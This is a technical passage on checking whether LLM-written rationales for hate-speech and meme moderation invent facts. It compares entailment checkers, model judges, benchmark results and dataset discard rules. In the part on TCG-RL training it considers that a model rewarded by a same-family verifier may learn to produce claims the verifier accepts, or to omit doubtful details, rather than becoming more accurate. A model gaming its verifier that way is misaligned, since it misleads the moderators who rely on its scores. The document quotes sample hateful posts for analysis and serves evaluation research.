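Two kinds of model can verify claims against a text. An entailment model takes a premise (here the post) and a hypothesis (the claim). It estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. *HalluScan* (2026) uses one called DeBERTa-v3-large, finds the passage most similar to each claim, and calculates

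hallucination score = 1 − average of *P*(entailment | passage, claim)

A post is usually short enough to serve as the passage itself.

These models are small and cheap to run. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls a large language model only once, to extract the claims, and leaves the verification to an entailment model. It splits the source into chunks *k* and scores each claim *c* by weighing the best evidence for it against the best evidence against it:

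score(*c*) = max *P*(entailment | *k*, *c*) − max *P*(contradiction | *k*, *c*)

An invented fact would usually score close to 0, because a post rarely contradicts it. For example, a complaint about bakeries closing doesn't rule out that the bakeries are in Bradford. If a team sets the cutoff to catch contradictions, it will therefore miss most invented facts.

The alternative is a model judge, a general language model that receives the source and the claims in a prompt. In *VERDI* (2026), the judge uses one call to extract the claims, mark each as "verified", "fabricated", "not found" or similar, and reach an overall verdict. A program then looks up the judge's quotations in the source and accepts those that share at least 80% of their words with it. That threshold seems too low for posts, since a five-word quotation could pass even if one word, such as "not", were changed.

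Model judges also have more trouble recognising missing evidence than contradictions. *When Citations Mislead* (2026) tested seven models on claims that court decisions supported, contradicted or did not contain, and missing evidence was the main difficulty. The safest model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrongly found support in 3.47% of cases. An invented fact is also a claim that the source does not contain, but it may be easier to catch in moderation because a post is much quicker to search than a court decision.

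### How accurate text checkers are

The standard test for these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each claim has a source document and a human label. The test's measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. In November 2026, the six best published systems scored between 77.8% and 79.5%.

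In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a system that their company sells. It combines a frontier language model with two "decision models", which answer fixed questions with a probability instead of text. They also ran each model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
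| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Decision model B misses a third of the unsupported claims and the frontier model only a fifth, although all four have almost the same score in the last column. The catch rate matters most to a team that wants to keep invented facts out, but each false alarm can lead the team to discard a usable rationale.

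Checkers do only slightly better on short sources. On the full test, GauntletScore reached 81.0% on documents under 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 words or more. Decision model A reached 80.2% and 74.7%. A checker should therefore do somewhat better on posts than on long articles, but short sources alone won't make it reliable.

Some of the errors may be in the benchmark. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models and one specialised verifier on examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They found that about 16% of the examples were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which noticeably affected the ranking of the models. On one part of LLM-AggreFact, all the leading systems score about 60%, which could be due to unclear labels as much as to hard claims. Seo and colleagues also found that frontier models were among the best checkers when the prompt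 included a few worked examples. A moderation team can take such examples from claims its own reviewers have marked.

When both decision models were highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. This covered about a fifth of the claims, so a team could accept such claims automatically and have reviewers check only the rest. The accuracy would be lower for a model that invents more facts, since 78% of the claims in the benchmark were supported.

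The 11 datasets cover news, meetings, Wikipedia and answers to questions, where sources are mostly literal. None of the datasets consists of hateful posts.

### When the right reading is not in the words

Checkers already make mistakes on ordinary paraphrase. GauntletScore rejected 29% of the supported claims in the Wikipedia part of LLM-AggreFact. Most of the wrong rejections that Hobbs and Hinson sampled involved a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail, although AI agents, not people, read that sample. GauntletScore also rejected 35% of the supported claims in one-sentence news summaries, which paraphrase heavily.

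A correct rationale for implicit hate has to go beyond paraphrase and state something the post does not, because the writer relies on readers to supply the insult. The fictional bakery post is an example: "Third bakery gone from our high street this year. Thanks, diversity." The annotator's note is "target: immigrants". The last column of the table shows the result of a strict reading of the post and note, not a particular model's output.

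| Claim in the rationale | Careful reader | Strict entailment |
|---|---|---|
| The high street has lost a third bakery | Supported | Entailed |
| The thanks are sarcastic | Inferable | Neither entailed nor contradicted |
| The author blames immigrants | Supported | Neither: the note names a target but no blame |
| The high street is in Bradford | Unsupported | Neither |
| The author wants to drive immigrants out | Unsupported | Neither |

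Two sound readings and two invented facts end up in the same class. Lowering the cutoff won't separate them, because there is no reason to expect an entailment model to score the sarcasm higher than the street's location. The model may even score the sarcasm lower if it treats the thanks as literal.

A model judge can recognise sarcasm and stereotypes because it has learned from text how people use them. But the same training can lead it to treat an invented event as supported. If its training text often mentioned Twitter suspending accounts, the judge may accept GPT-3's "recent controversy" as a reasonable reading of the tweet about banning Nazis. A stricter prompt would reduce this risk but make the judge reject more interpretations that are sound.

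It makes more sense to apply a different standard to each type of claim. For an event, a place or a person's identity, the judge should accept only what the material states. For the meaning of the words, it can accept what a careful reader would conclude, as long as it quotes the words and explains how they support that conclusion. The premise should also include the annotator's note and any glossary entry from the original prompt, or the judge will reject claims that the model took from them. If the material is sarcastic and no note identifies the target, a person should review it. This division is based on what each type of evidence can establish, but the benchmarks above don't test it.

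### Rationales about memes

With images, the verifier must also recognise what a picture shows. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested rationales on four collections of memes:

- **Harm-C:** 3,544 memes about COVID-19
- **Harm-P:** 3,552 memes about US politics
- **MAMI:** 11,000 memes, labelled for misogyny
- **PrideMM:** 5,063 images about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement

They used five models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They tried direct prompting, where the model describes the meme, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict, as well as eight more elaborate methods, but they did not try every method on every model.

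Their Visual Evidence Score is the supported share from the FaithScore procedure. For a rationale *r* that makes *n* visual claims *e*₁ to *e*ₙ about an image *I*, it is

VES(*r*, *I*) = (1/*n*) × [*s*(*e*₁, *I*) + … + *s*(*e*ₙ, *I*)]

where *s* is 1 if the verifier finds the claim supported and 0 if not. Qwen3-32B extracted the claims and Qwen3-VL-32B verified them. The table gives average scores for direct prompting, in percent.

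| Model | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.3 | 76.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.1 | 74.5 | 80.6 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.5 | 73.4 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 85.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.8 | 72.5 | 78.4 | 72.8 |

By this measure, about one in four or five visual claims was unsupported. Model size had no consistent effect. On all four datasets, the larger Qwen2.5 model scored lower than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen3 model scored higher.

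Better verdicts did not guarantee better descriptions either, so one measure can't replace the other. The Thyme method trains a model to crop, enlarge and rotate parts of the picture before it answers. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised accuracy on Harm-C from 66.4% to 78.9%, but the supported share fell from 73.3% to 71.4%. On PrideMM both rose, accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6% and the supported share from 75.7% to 77.5%.

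The lowest support scores mostly came from U-CoT+, which converts the meme into a written description and then reasons from that text alone. On Harm-C it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 72.0% but lowered support to 63.9%. A long description gives the model more chances to be wrong, and later steps can't correct a mistake because they don't use the image.

### Why details fail more often than objects

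The models that Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested made more mistakes about attributes and relations than about basic visual facts, probably because details are harder to make out. A model can recognise a man from his general shape, but to report what a label says, it has to read small print. To report who is speaking to whom, it has to identify both people and the link between them, so a mistake about either person makes the relation wrong too. One rationale gave a cartoon penguin the name of a character from another series, so its claim about who spoke a line was also wrong, although the line itself was in the image.

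In the bleach meme, Thyme correctly identified a man holding a container but, even after zooming in, mislabeled the contents as "cough drops". Nearly everything else in its description was right, but this error made a dangerous suggestion look like a "benign political joke".

The mistake also shows how much the score depends on the extraction step. A language model could turn the same phrase into one claim ("the container holds cough drops") or several ("there are cough drops", "the man is holding cough drops"). The more claims it extracts from the phrase, the more a single misreading lowers the score. The model could also classify the error under objects in one case and relations in the other.

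The paper's categories are unclear. The main text treats the number of objects as a basic visual fact, but the appendix treats it as an attribute. The appendix limits attributes to colours and numbers and groups all other properties with the basic facts. This does not affect the finding about relations, but the finding about attributes may have little relevance to small print on labels.

Not every failed claim would matter to a moderator. One rationale described a screenshot from the television series *Red Dwarf* and named Chris Barrie as the actor who plays Rimmer. This is true, but the researchers counted it as a hallucination because the image carries no credit. That is correct if the image must support each claim, but the error is harmless compared with mistaking bleach for cough drops, and a simple percentage of failed claims gives both the same weight.

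### What the attribution score counts

Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured attribution errors only in rationales without visual errors, which a text-only judge read without the image. The Safety Attribution Score combines the rates of three errors, over-flagging (OF), under-flagging (UF) and mis-attribution (MA):

SAS = 1 − (OF + UF + MA)/3

The scores are hard to interpret, because the formulas for the errors differ from the instructions to the judge.

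| Error | Under the formula | Under the judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Over-flagging | The model calls a harmless meme harmful and names a harm | No reasonable reader could accept the harmful reading, given the facts in the rationale |
| Under-flagging | The model calls a harmful meme harmless and names no harm | The rationale describes clearly harmful content and then explains it away |
| Mis-attribution | The named harm differs from the annotators' record | The judge picks the target that the rationale names, for comparison with the record |

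The formula counts practically every false alarm as an attribution error, since a model that calls a meme harmful nearly always gives a reason. The prompt, however, excludes false alarms with a defensible reason. The two differ just as much on under-flagging, where a rationale that overlooks a slur is an error under the formula, but the judge is instructed to ignore the omission. According to the appendix, the judge received these prompts, so the scores probably follow them and are more lenient than the formulas suggest.

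This also affects the finding that models invent harm more often than they overlook it. If the judge ignored harm that a rationale missed, it could hardly measure how often models overlook harm. The pattern also doesn't hold on every dataset. On the misogyny memes, with direct prompting, Qwen3-VL-32B had an under-flagging rate of 17.5% and an over-flagging rate of 4.1%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 34.8% and 15.8%.

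Mis-attribution was highest on PrideMM, where it affected 33% to 45% of the relevant rationales from the three newer models under direct prompting. Some of these errors may arise because the annotators recorded the meme's stance towards the Pride movement, whereas the published prompt has the judge name a target. Other rates seem to be based on very few rationales, since scores such as 33.3%, 37.5% and 50.0% are typical of small samples.

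Both scores can miss invented context. The image verifier checks only claims about what is visible, and the attribution judge is not given the meme. If a rationale said that a meme responded to last week's court ruling, the extraction step could exclude that statement as interpretation, and the judge would have nothing to check it against. A team that reviews memes needs a separate check for claims about events and authors.

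### Training a model to make supported claims

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also used the supported share to train a model. Their method, TCG-RL, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and works as follows:

1. The untrained model explains every training meme without image tools, and the scoring procedure gives each explanation a reference score.
2. The model in training writes eight rationales for a meme, with tools for cropping, resizing and rotating the image.
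3. Each rationale earns rewards for the right format, the right verdict and well-supported claims.
4. A further reward depends on the difference Δ between the rationale's supported share and the reference score. It is +λ if Δ is greater than a small margin ε, −λ if Δ is below −ε, and 0 in between.
5. The training algorithm makes the better-rewarded rationales more likely.

The table shows the supported share after different kinds of training, in percent.

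| Dataset | No training | Reward for format and verdict | Plus reward for support | Plus comparison with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 73.3 | 71.2 | 81.9 | 94.5 |
| Harm-P | 76.4 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 97.0 |
| MAMI | 81.4 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 97.8 |
| PrideMM | 75.7 | 75.6 | 86.7 | 95.8 |

Accuracy also rose over direct prompting on every dataset, for instance from 66.4% to 78.0% on Harm-C. The attribution score improved by 10.1 points on MAMI but by only 0.2 on Harm-P, so better descriptions did not always lead to better explanations of harm.

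These gains are large, but the same procedure supplied the training reward and measured the result. A model trained this way learns to write claims that the verifier accepts. These may be true, but they may also be claims that the verifier can't judge well or errors that both models share. Shared errors are a real possibility when both models belong to the same family. The paper reports no test of the verifier or the attribution judge against human judgements.

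The human check in FaithScore can't fill this gap, because it concerned other models and ordinary photographs. It does give an idea of how much verifier errors could matter. Suppose a verifier is wrong about 15% of claims, equally often in each direction. If a share *p* of the claims is really supported, the measured share is

0.85*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*) = 0.15 + 0.70*p*

The untrained model's measured 73.3% would then correspond to a true 83%. Even a perfect rationale would score only 85% on average, yet the trained model scored far above that. Either this verifier is much more accurate than assumed here, which is plausible for a newer model, or the trained model learned to make claims that the verifier tends to accept.

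Another possibility is that the trained model makes fewer claims that could be wrong. After training, its rationale for the bleach meme mentioned only "a political figure and a product". The verdict, "harmful", was correct, but a moderator would not learn from the rationale that the product is bleach. In a second example, Thyme misread a spray bottle as hand sanitizer and scored 0.867, while the trained model discussed only the caption and scored 1.000. The comparison reward doesn't prevent this, because a rationale can beat the reference by leaving out doubtful details, whether or not a tool helped. Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe the new rationales as more concise, but they don't report the number of claims per rationale in their comparison of methods.

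A convincing test would have people check a few hundred claims written before and after training, without knowing which were which. A verifier from another developer should score the same rationales, and the results should include the number of claims. Even if this test confirms the scores, many rationales will still contain an error. If each rationale makes ten independent claims and 97.8% of claims are supported, about 80% of rationales will be fully supported. If 94.5% of claims are supported, that falls to about 57%.

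### Consistent reasons can still be invented

Some automatic scores never compare the claims with the source. One is Human-Aligned Faithfulness, a 2025 measure of how well a model's reasons match an ideal justification. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version under a new name. Six metrics summarise how a model justifies its verdict and whether it then stays consistent with its reasons, and an invented event could improve several of them.

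| Metric | What it measures | Likely effect of an invented event |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | The model's confidence in its reasons, and their similarity to the text | Better, if the model is confident |
| Diversity in support | How much the reasons differ from each other | Better, because the event repeats no other reason |
| Unused internal information | New reasons the model adds when asked whether the text offers more | Little |
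| Unused external information | New reasons it adds when asked about outside context | Perhaps better, because the explanation already has background |
| Reason sufficiency | Whether it accepts each reason alone as enough for "toxic" | Depends on the model |
| Reason necessity | Whether it finds something missing when one reason for "non-toxic" is removed | Depends on the model |

Strength of support comes closest to a check against the post. For each reason, it is

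0.8 × confidence + 0.2 × similarity to the text

and the score for an explanation is the average over its reasons. Confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, with more weight on the words that matter most to the meaning. Suppose a model states an invented controversy with a confidence of 0.9 and an accurate but hesitant reading with 0.6, and both have a similarity of 0.5. The invention scores 0.82 and the accurate reading 0.58.

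The metrics do reveal contradictions within a model's argument. Llama 3.1-8B answered in about 40–60% of cases that its reasons were sufficient, yet added more at least 80% of the time. Llama 3.3-70B upheld its full set of reasons in more than 90% of cases, but scored only 0.06 to 0.14 on whether a single reason was enough. That low score may not be a fault, because Mothilal and colleagues assume that any one toxic element makes a text toxic, whereas a moderator might want to know who used a slur, and to whom, before deciding.

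The metrics were not validated against human judgements, because none were available, and the similarity measures need more study on implicit texts. The metrics also require the probabilities of individual words, which many commercial models don't provide. Where those probabilities are available, the scores could help a team choose between models whose claims are equally well supported. The scores can't show that a claim is supported, because a model can repeat an invented fact as consistently as a true one.

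## Rules for discarding an explanation: length, label agreement and relevance

Once a reviewer or a program has marked the claims in a rationale, someone has to decide whether to keep it. Teams that produce thousands of rationales usually do this with discard rules, which are criteria for rejection set in advance. HateCOT is a useful example because it lists its rules, although it gives little detail about how they were applied.

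### How HateCOT chose its explanations

Nghiem and Daumé required each of their eight source datasets to have more than 5,000 samples, both neutral and offensive labels, a definition for every label, and a record of whom the posts target or why annotators chose the label. When several people had annotated a post, the researchers used the majority label and joined the annotators' notes into one string.

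The prompt gave GPT-3.5-Turbo these notes along with the post, its label and the definitions, and asked for a brief paragraph that elaborates on the notes and explains step by step why the label fits. The printed template starts the answer with a statement that the post should have this label "because". For datasets without annotators' reasons, the prompt asked instead how the post targets the recorded group. Three of the eight datasets recorded only targets, and they account for 21,720 of the 52,137 released items (42%). For these items, GPT-3.5-Turbo had at most a human record of whom the post targeted, without a human explanation of how.

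The researchers read 20 randomly chosen explanations from each dataset. They checked that each one had a coherent style, was consistent with the label, and fitted the label's definition. None of these criteria concerns invented facts. If the explanations were not good enough, the researchers revised the prompt and tried again.

Nghiem and Daumé mention invented facts only in their appendix, which lists the rules for discarding explanations. They discarded any that were too verbose, that gave a different label from the human one, or that "conjure incorrect and/or irrelevant facts to the context". They rarely found a wrong label, and suggest that the human notes guided the model to the right one. Giving the model the start of its answer probably helped too.

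The paper doesn't specify the length at which an explanation becomes too verbose, how many explanations each rule removed, how many people reviewed them, or how often the reviewers agreed. Most importantly, it doesn't make clear whether anyone read all 52,137 items. The abstract calls the explanations "human-curated", which could mean a full review or a review of samples, but the appendix section is titled "Quality Review of Sample Explanations", which suggests samples. Reading everything at 30 seconds per item would have taken about 434 hours, and researchers who put in that much work would normally mention it.

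The researchers collected three explanations per post, and the number of released items from each of the eight datasets is a multiple of three. If reviewers had deleted single explanations throughout the corpus, the chance of all eight numbers being multiples of three would be about 1 in 6,600. So the researchers probably either replaced every explanation they discarded, deleted all three explanations of a post together, or applied the rules only to the samples. If they read only the 160 sampled explanations, they saw 0.3% of the corpus.

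Users can't settle the question from the dataset. The release notes list columns for the post, label, target and explanation, but none for the annotators' reasons or the result of any review.

### Checking a published example

In one explanation printed in the paper, GPT-3.5-Turbo added that women "only date attractive men" to a complaint about women who "think they're so much hotter than they are". It also wrote that the post, labelled "Offensive", implies that women are superficial and mean. The printed notes contain two statements, one repeating the post's insult for women and the other that women are stuck up.

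Nothing in the published example supports the claim about dating, but that isn't enough to show the claim was invented, because GPT-3.5-Turbo may have received more notes than the paper prints.

The post comes from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which Sap, Gabriel and colleagues built for *Social Bias Frames* (2019). Three annotators reviewed each post, and each one who thought it targeted a group wrote two to four stereotypes about that group. If all three had named women, they would have written six to twelve statements, perhaps with some duplicates. The two printed statements could be the complete record if only one annotator saw an attack on women, or they could be a selection.

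The model may have copied the statements "women only date attractive men", "women are superficial" and "women are mean". All three fit the simple patterns that Sap and colleagues asked for, such as "women are" followed by an adjective, or a group followed by a verb.

To find out whether the model invented the claim that women only date attractive men, a team can read every annotator's statements for the post in SBIC and check which of them went into the prompt. If an annotator made the claim, the model repeated a doubtful human reading, and the team should correct the notes. If no annotator did, the model invented it, and the team should change the prompt or discard the explanation. This check takes seconds if the team saves each prompt next to its rationale.

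The explanation is 45 words long and supports the human label, so neither a length limit nor a check for label agreement would remove it. Someone would find the problem only by comparing the claim about dating with the post and the notes.

### Length

A length limit is the easiest rule to apply because a program can count words. Counting atomic claims is better, since twenty words can contain one claim or five. The team can set the limit by reading a trial batch and noting how many claims a good explanation needs.

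Shorter rationales contain fewer invented facts because they contain fewer claims. A length limit also removes repetition and general background, where models often include made-up events.

But each remaining claim is as likely to be invented as before. GPT-3 invented the controversy about Twitter bans in response to a prompt whose answers averaged only 28 words. A length limit strict enough to remove that sentence would also have removed most good rationales.

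When a length limit removes valid explanations, they are mostly for difficult posts. One sentence is enough to explain an open insult, but an explanation of the joke about dark humour that "picks cotton" has to mention skin colour, slavery and the link between them. A strict limit therefore leaves a collection that explains obvious hate well but coded hate poorly, although readers most need explanations of coded hate.

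Readers' ratings don't provide a natural length cutoff either. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (Mishra, Rahman and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers rated explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote for answers to multiple-choice questions. Conciseness correlated with overall acceptability at 0.60 for elementary science questions, but at only 0.09 for common-sense questions.

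Shortening a long rationale is usually better than discarding it. An editor can delete whole claims without creating new ones. Asking a model for a shorter version is riskier, because "may refer to" can turn into "refers to". Someone therefore has to check the new version from the beginning.

### Label agreement

A program can apply this rule by comparing the label named in the rationale with the human label. This tests very little if the prompt has already supplied the label, as in HateCOT, because a rationale can open with "this post is hateful because" and then describe a harmless complaint. A more informative test is to hide the label and any sentence that names it, then ask a second reader which label the rest of the argument supports.

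The label agreement rule discards explanations that contradict their labels. Such explanations would confuse a moderator and could teach a smaller model to give a verdict that doesn't follow from its reasons.

Filtering by label agreement keeps explanations that give false reasons for the right label, which are common when models explain memes. HateCOT includes an example on the form used to collect ratings of explanations from models trained on its data. The post gives white southerners a reason to stop giving money to the NFL, the American football league. The explanation argues for the label "Incitement" and calls the NFL "a known hate group and ideology". The definition of incitement on the same form includes "elevating known hate groups and ideologies", so the model seems to have invented the claim to fit the definition. The argument also fails on its own terms, because calling for a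 boycott of the NFL hardly elevates it. If the annotators had also chosen "Incitement", label agreement would keep this explanation. Raters used the form to score how persuasive and sound each explanation was, but it had no question about invented facts.

The rule also enforces mistaken labels. In SBIC, two annotators agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time. From this we can estimate how often the three annotators of a post were unanimous. If we treat the answer as a simple yes or no, a unanimous post has three agreeing pairs out of three and a split post has one out of three. Writing *u* for the share of unanimous posts,

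*u* + (1 − *u*)/3 = 0.76

so *u* is 0.64, and about 36% of posts had a two-to-one vote. (Annotators could also answer "maybe", which makes this a rough figure.) The majority may well be right about most of these posts. Still, for roughly a third of the corpus, label agreement would discard a rationale for a conclusion that one of the three annotators had reached.

Automatic retries increase the risk of keeping an invented justification. Suppose a label is wrong, and 80% of the model's rationales correctly state that the post doesn't fit it. The other 20% justify the label, possibly with invented facts. If the program tries up to five times and keeps the first rationale that agrees with the label, it will end up with a justification 67% of the time. In those cases, it discards any correct rationales and keeps the one most likely to contain an invented fact. A rationale that disagrees with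 its label should therefore go to a person who can check the label before the model tries again.

### Relevance and support

HateCOT's rule against "incorrect and/or irrelevant facts" covers claims that are false or have no bearing on the label, but it omits claims that are true and relevant yet unsupported, such as a link to a real riot that nothing in the post mentions.

Reviewers can ask whether each claim strengthens the case for the label, and which words in the post, the notes or the other supplied material support it. They can remove an irrelevant claim without checking its support. A relevant claim without support needs the most care, because the rest of the explanation may not justify the label once that claim is removed.

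If a rationale intended for training data contains an unsupported claim, it is simplest to discard the whole rationale, since a model can produce another. If the rationale is for a notice to a user, an editor can delete the claim and keep the rest, as long as the remaining claims still justify the label.

The relevance rule is the only one of the three that checks facts, but it is also the slowest to apply and relies most on judgement. The released HateCOT file omits the annotators' reasons, so claims that GPT-3.5-Turbo copied from them will look invented to anyone reviewing the file.

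One shortcut is to check only whether the explanation names the right target. Nghiem and Daumé tested this on 200 explanations per dataset from each of three models they had trained, using GPT-4 to judge whether each explanation mentioned at least one of the groups that annotators had recorded as targets.

| Dataset | Explanations that named a recorded target |
|---|---|
| HateCheck (synthetic test posts) | 93.5–96.5% |
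| HateXplain | 71.0–74.0% |
| Latent Hate (tweets, many of them covertly hostile) | 44.5–51.0% |

As a discard rule, this test would remove about half of the explanations for Latent Hate. Many of them may have been acceptable, because annotators described the targets of these tweets in their own words and often listed several, which makes a match harder to judge. The test would also keep some explanations it should reject. GPT-4 was told to count a subgroup as correct, so "asylum seekers" would pass where the annotator wrote "immigrants", even if nothing in the post suggests asylum seekers. An explanation that names the right group and adds a wrong one would pass too.

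### Four rationales under the three rules

The post and rationales below are made up for illustration. An annotator has labelled this post hateful and noted "target: immigrants":

> Another phone shop that only takes cash. Guess what they're really selling.

The length limit is 40 words.

| Rationale | Length | Label agreement | Relevance and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** The post responds to a police raid on a phone shop and portrays immigrants as criminals. | Pass | Pass | Fail: no raid in the material |
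| **B.** The author finds it suspicious that the shop only takes cash. "Guess what they're really selling" tells readers that the phones are a front and leaves them to think of something illegal. The annotator's note says that "they" are immigrants. The post therefore presents immigrants who open shops as criminals. | Fail: 50 words | Pass | Pass |
| **C.** The author suspects a shop of selling something illegal. The post does not mention immigrants, so it is not hateful. | Pass | Fail | Pass |
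| **D.** The post is about immigrants and complains that a phone shop does not accept cards, which is hateful. | Pass | Pass | Fail: refusing cards is no reason for the label |

All four fail one rule, but not all of them should be discarded. If the raid were removed, A would be a fair summary and could stay. B is the best of the four and only needs shortening, for example to "The author hints that a cash-only phone shop, which the note links to immigrants, is a front for crime."

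A person should review C. The model that wrote it had no access to whatever led the annotator to write "immigrants", and a reader who has only the post might well agree with C. If the annotator had seen a thread about immigrants, the label is probably right and the model should be given the thread; otherwise, the label may be wrong.

D contains no invented facts, but it doesn't explain the label. A model could write rationales like this for every post by restating the text and adding the label, and a team that checked only whether the post supported each rationale would keep them all.

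### Choosing the best of five

A team can generate several rationales for each post and keep the best, instead of discarding bad ones one by one. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) tried this with GPT-3 in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*. The model explained answers to common-sense multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA) and judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). GPT-3 always received the correct answer, so the setting resembles a prompt that contains the human label.

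GPT-3 wrote five explanations per item, and three crowdworkers voted on whether each was acceptable. The researchers trained a smaller model, T0-3B, on the votes for about 4,500 explanations per task. This filter then chose one explanation for each new item. The table shows how often all three crowdworkers had accepted the chosen explanation.

| How the explanation was chosen | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
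|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| By a filter that saw only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| By GPT-3's own probability | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| By the full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice from the five | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The full filter worked better than relying on GPT-3's own probabilities, but much of its performance had little to do with the item. A filter that was not given the question (second row) still achieved more than half of the full filter's improvement over a random choice on both tasks. It must have relied on features such as grammar and general plausibility. These features cannot reveal an invented fact about a post, because detecting one requires checking the explanation against the post.

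Crowdworkers' acceptability votes correlated only weakly with factuality (0.17), less than with grammar (0.31) or support for the label (0.22). Workers typically took 35 to 39 seconds to vote on five explanations, or under eight seconds each, which is too little time to check every claim.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also had people rate the explanations in cases where the filter had replaced GPT-3's default. On a scale from −1 to 1, the new explanations for CommonsenseQA scored much higher for new information (0.7 against 0.1) and for supporting the answer (0.9 against 0.5). They scored slightly lower for factuality (0.7 against 0.8), a statistically significant difference, but factuality did not fall on SNLI. Raters judged factuality before they saw the question, so the scores measure whether a statement is generally true, not whether the item supports it.

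This would be a poor trade-off for content labels. New information is useful in a common-sense explanation, where the facts are about the world in general. In an explanation of a post, much of the new information will be about an event or author the model has no information about. A filter trained to select informative rationales could therefore favor those with invented context.

The filter also returns the best of five explanations even if all five are bad, so it can't serve as a discard rule without a minimum score. On CommonsenseQA, 18% of the items had no explanation that all three crowdworkers accepted. A team could also train the filter to judge instead whether the material supports every claim, and give it the post and the notes as input. That would make each vote slower and more expensive, and the experiments don't show how well such a filter would work.

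### Withholding a rationale when the label is doubtful

In another comparison relevant to wrong labels, the researchers had GPT-3 answer the questions itself, then compared its explanations for items it had answered correctly and incorrectly. All the explanations were for the correct answer, so on the items it got wrong, GPT-3 was explaining an answer it had not chosen. On CommonsenseQA, the explanations for those items contained more new information (0.3 against 0.0) and were less factual (0.7 against 0.9), but people rated both groups equally acceptable (0.5). On SNLI, factuality was the same in both groups.

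The CommonsenseQA result may mean that GPT-3 invented more facts when it had to justify an unfamiliar answer. The items it got wrong were probably also harder, which alone could explain the lower factuality. Either way, disagreement between a model and its assigned label is a useful warning of invented facts, and a vote on acceptability may not provide that warning.

Mishra and colleagues used disagreement between two models to decide whether to write a rationale. In their system, a specialised model called QAGNN answers a question, and GPT-3.5 normally explains that answer even if it is wrong. They added a review step in which GPT-3.5 first answers the question five times. If its most frequent answer matches QAGNN's, it writes the rationale. Otherwise, the user sees QAGNN's answer without one.

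Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) report that simple checks of this kind stopped up to 71% of wrong answers from receiving a rationale. In the paper's 2023 preprint, the review caught 187 of 321 wrong answers (58%) on common-sense questions, compared with 166 when GPT-3.5 answered only once. On elementary science questions, it caught 110 of 155 (71%), compared with 102. The other 179 wrong answers across both sets still received a rationale arguing for them.

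Mishra and colleagues don't report how many correct answers lost their rationale, and that number could easily be larger than the number of wrong answers that did. Suppose a system labels 800 of 1,000 posts correctly, and a reviewing model catches 58% of the 200 errors but also disagrees with 20% of the correct labels. The filter would withhold 116 rationales for wrong labels and 160 rationales for correct labels, which readers should have had.

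Disagreement between models is harder to interpret in moderation than in a quiz with an answer key, because two different labels for a sarcastic post may both be defensible. Models that agree may also share a mistake. Even when the label is right, the review step does not protect against invented facts in the rationale that follows.

Withholding the explanation but keeping the decision creates a further problem, which Mishra and colleagues discuss as "fairwashing". Users who see good explanations for confident answers and none for doubtful ones may trust the system more than they should. On a platform, users would receive the doubtful decisions without a reason. It would be fairer to review the decision whenever there is disagreement, and to write the notice only once a person has confirmed the decision.

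### An order for applying the rules

If each rule can only keep or discard a whole rationale, the order of the rules doesn't change which rationales survive, but it does change how long the checks take. Suppose that checking label and length takes 5 seconds per rationale and removes 20%, while checking support takes 2 minutes and removes 30%. For 1,000 rationales, starting with the quick checks takes about 28 hours, and starting with support takes about 34.

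Once editors can shorten or repair rationales, the order also affects the result. A support check applies only to the wording that the reviewer saw, so it should come after any rewriting. This suggests the following order:

1. **Check the label before requesting a rationale.** A second annotator or a model labels the post without seeing the first label. If they disagree, a person decides.
2. **Check that the rationale argues for the label.** If it doesn't, send it to a person with the post and don't retry automatically.
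3. **Delete irrelevant claims, then apply the length limit.** If the rationale is still too long, shorten it, or allow an exception for a post that needs several steps of explanation.
4. **Check every remaining claim for support.** Delete the claims that fail.
5. **Read what is left.** If it no longer justifies the label, discard it. A new attempt has to start again at step 2.

The first step adds a little work for every post, but it comes before the model has to justify a doubtful label. Later rules can only remove the facts the model invents to justify such a label, and they will miss some.

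The relevance check comes before the length check because deleting digressions often brings a good rationale under the limit. In the phone shop example, though, every sentence of B contributes to the argument, so an editor would have to condense it. The condensed version would then go through the support check like any other rationale.

The team should limit retries in step 5 and record each one. If a model needs six attempts to produce a rationale that passes, the sixth may have passed because its invented facts were harder to notice. Two failed attempts are a good reason to give the post to a person.

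A filter trained on acceptability votes works best as the last step, choosing among rationales that have already passed the support check. At that stage, it helps to select for clear and informative writing. If the filter ran first, it might discard a plainer rationale with no invented facts before reviewers saw it.

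## What filtering costs in coverage and quality

Every discard rule removes some sound rationales and lets some faulty ones through. Three rates determine how many:

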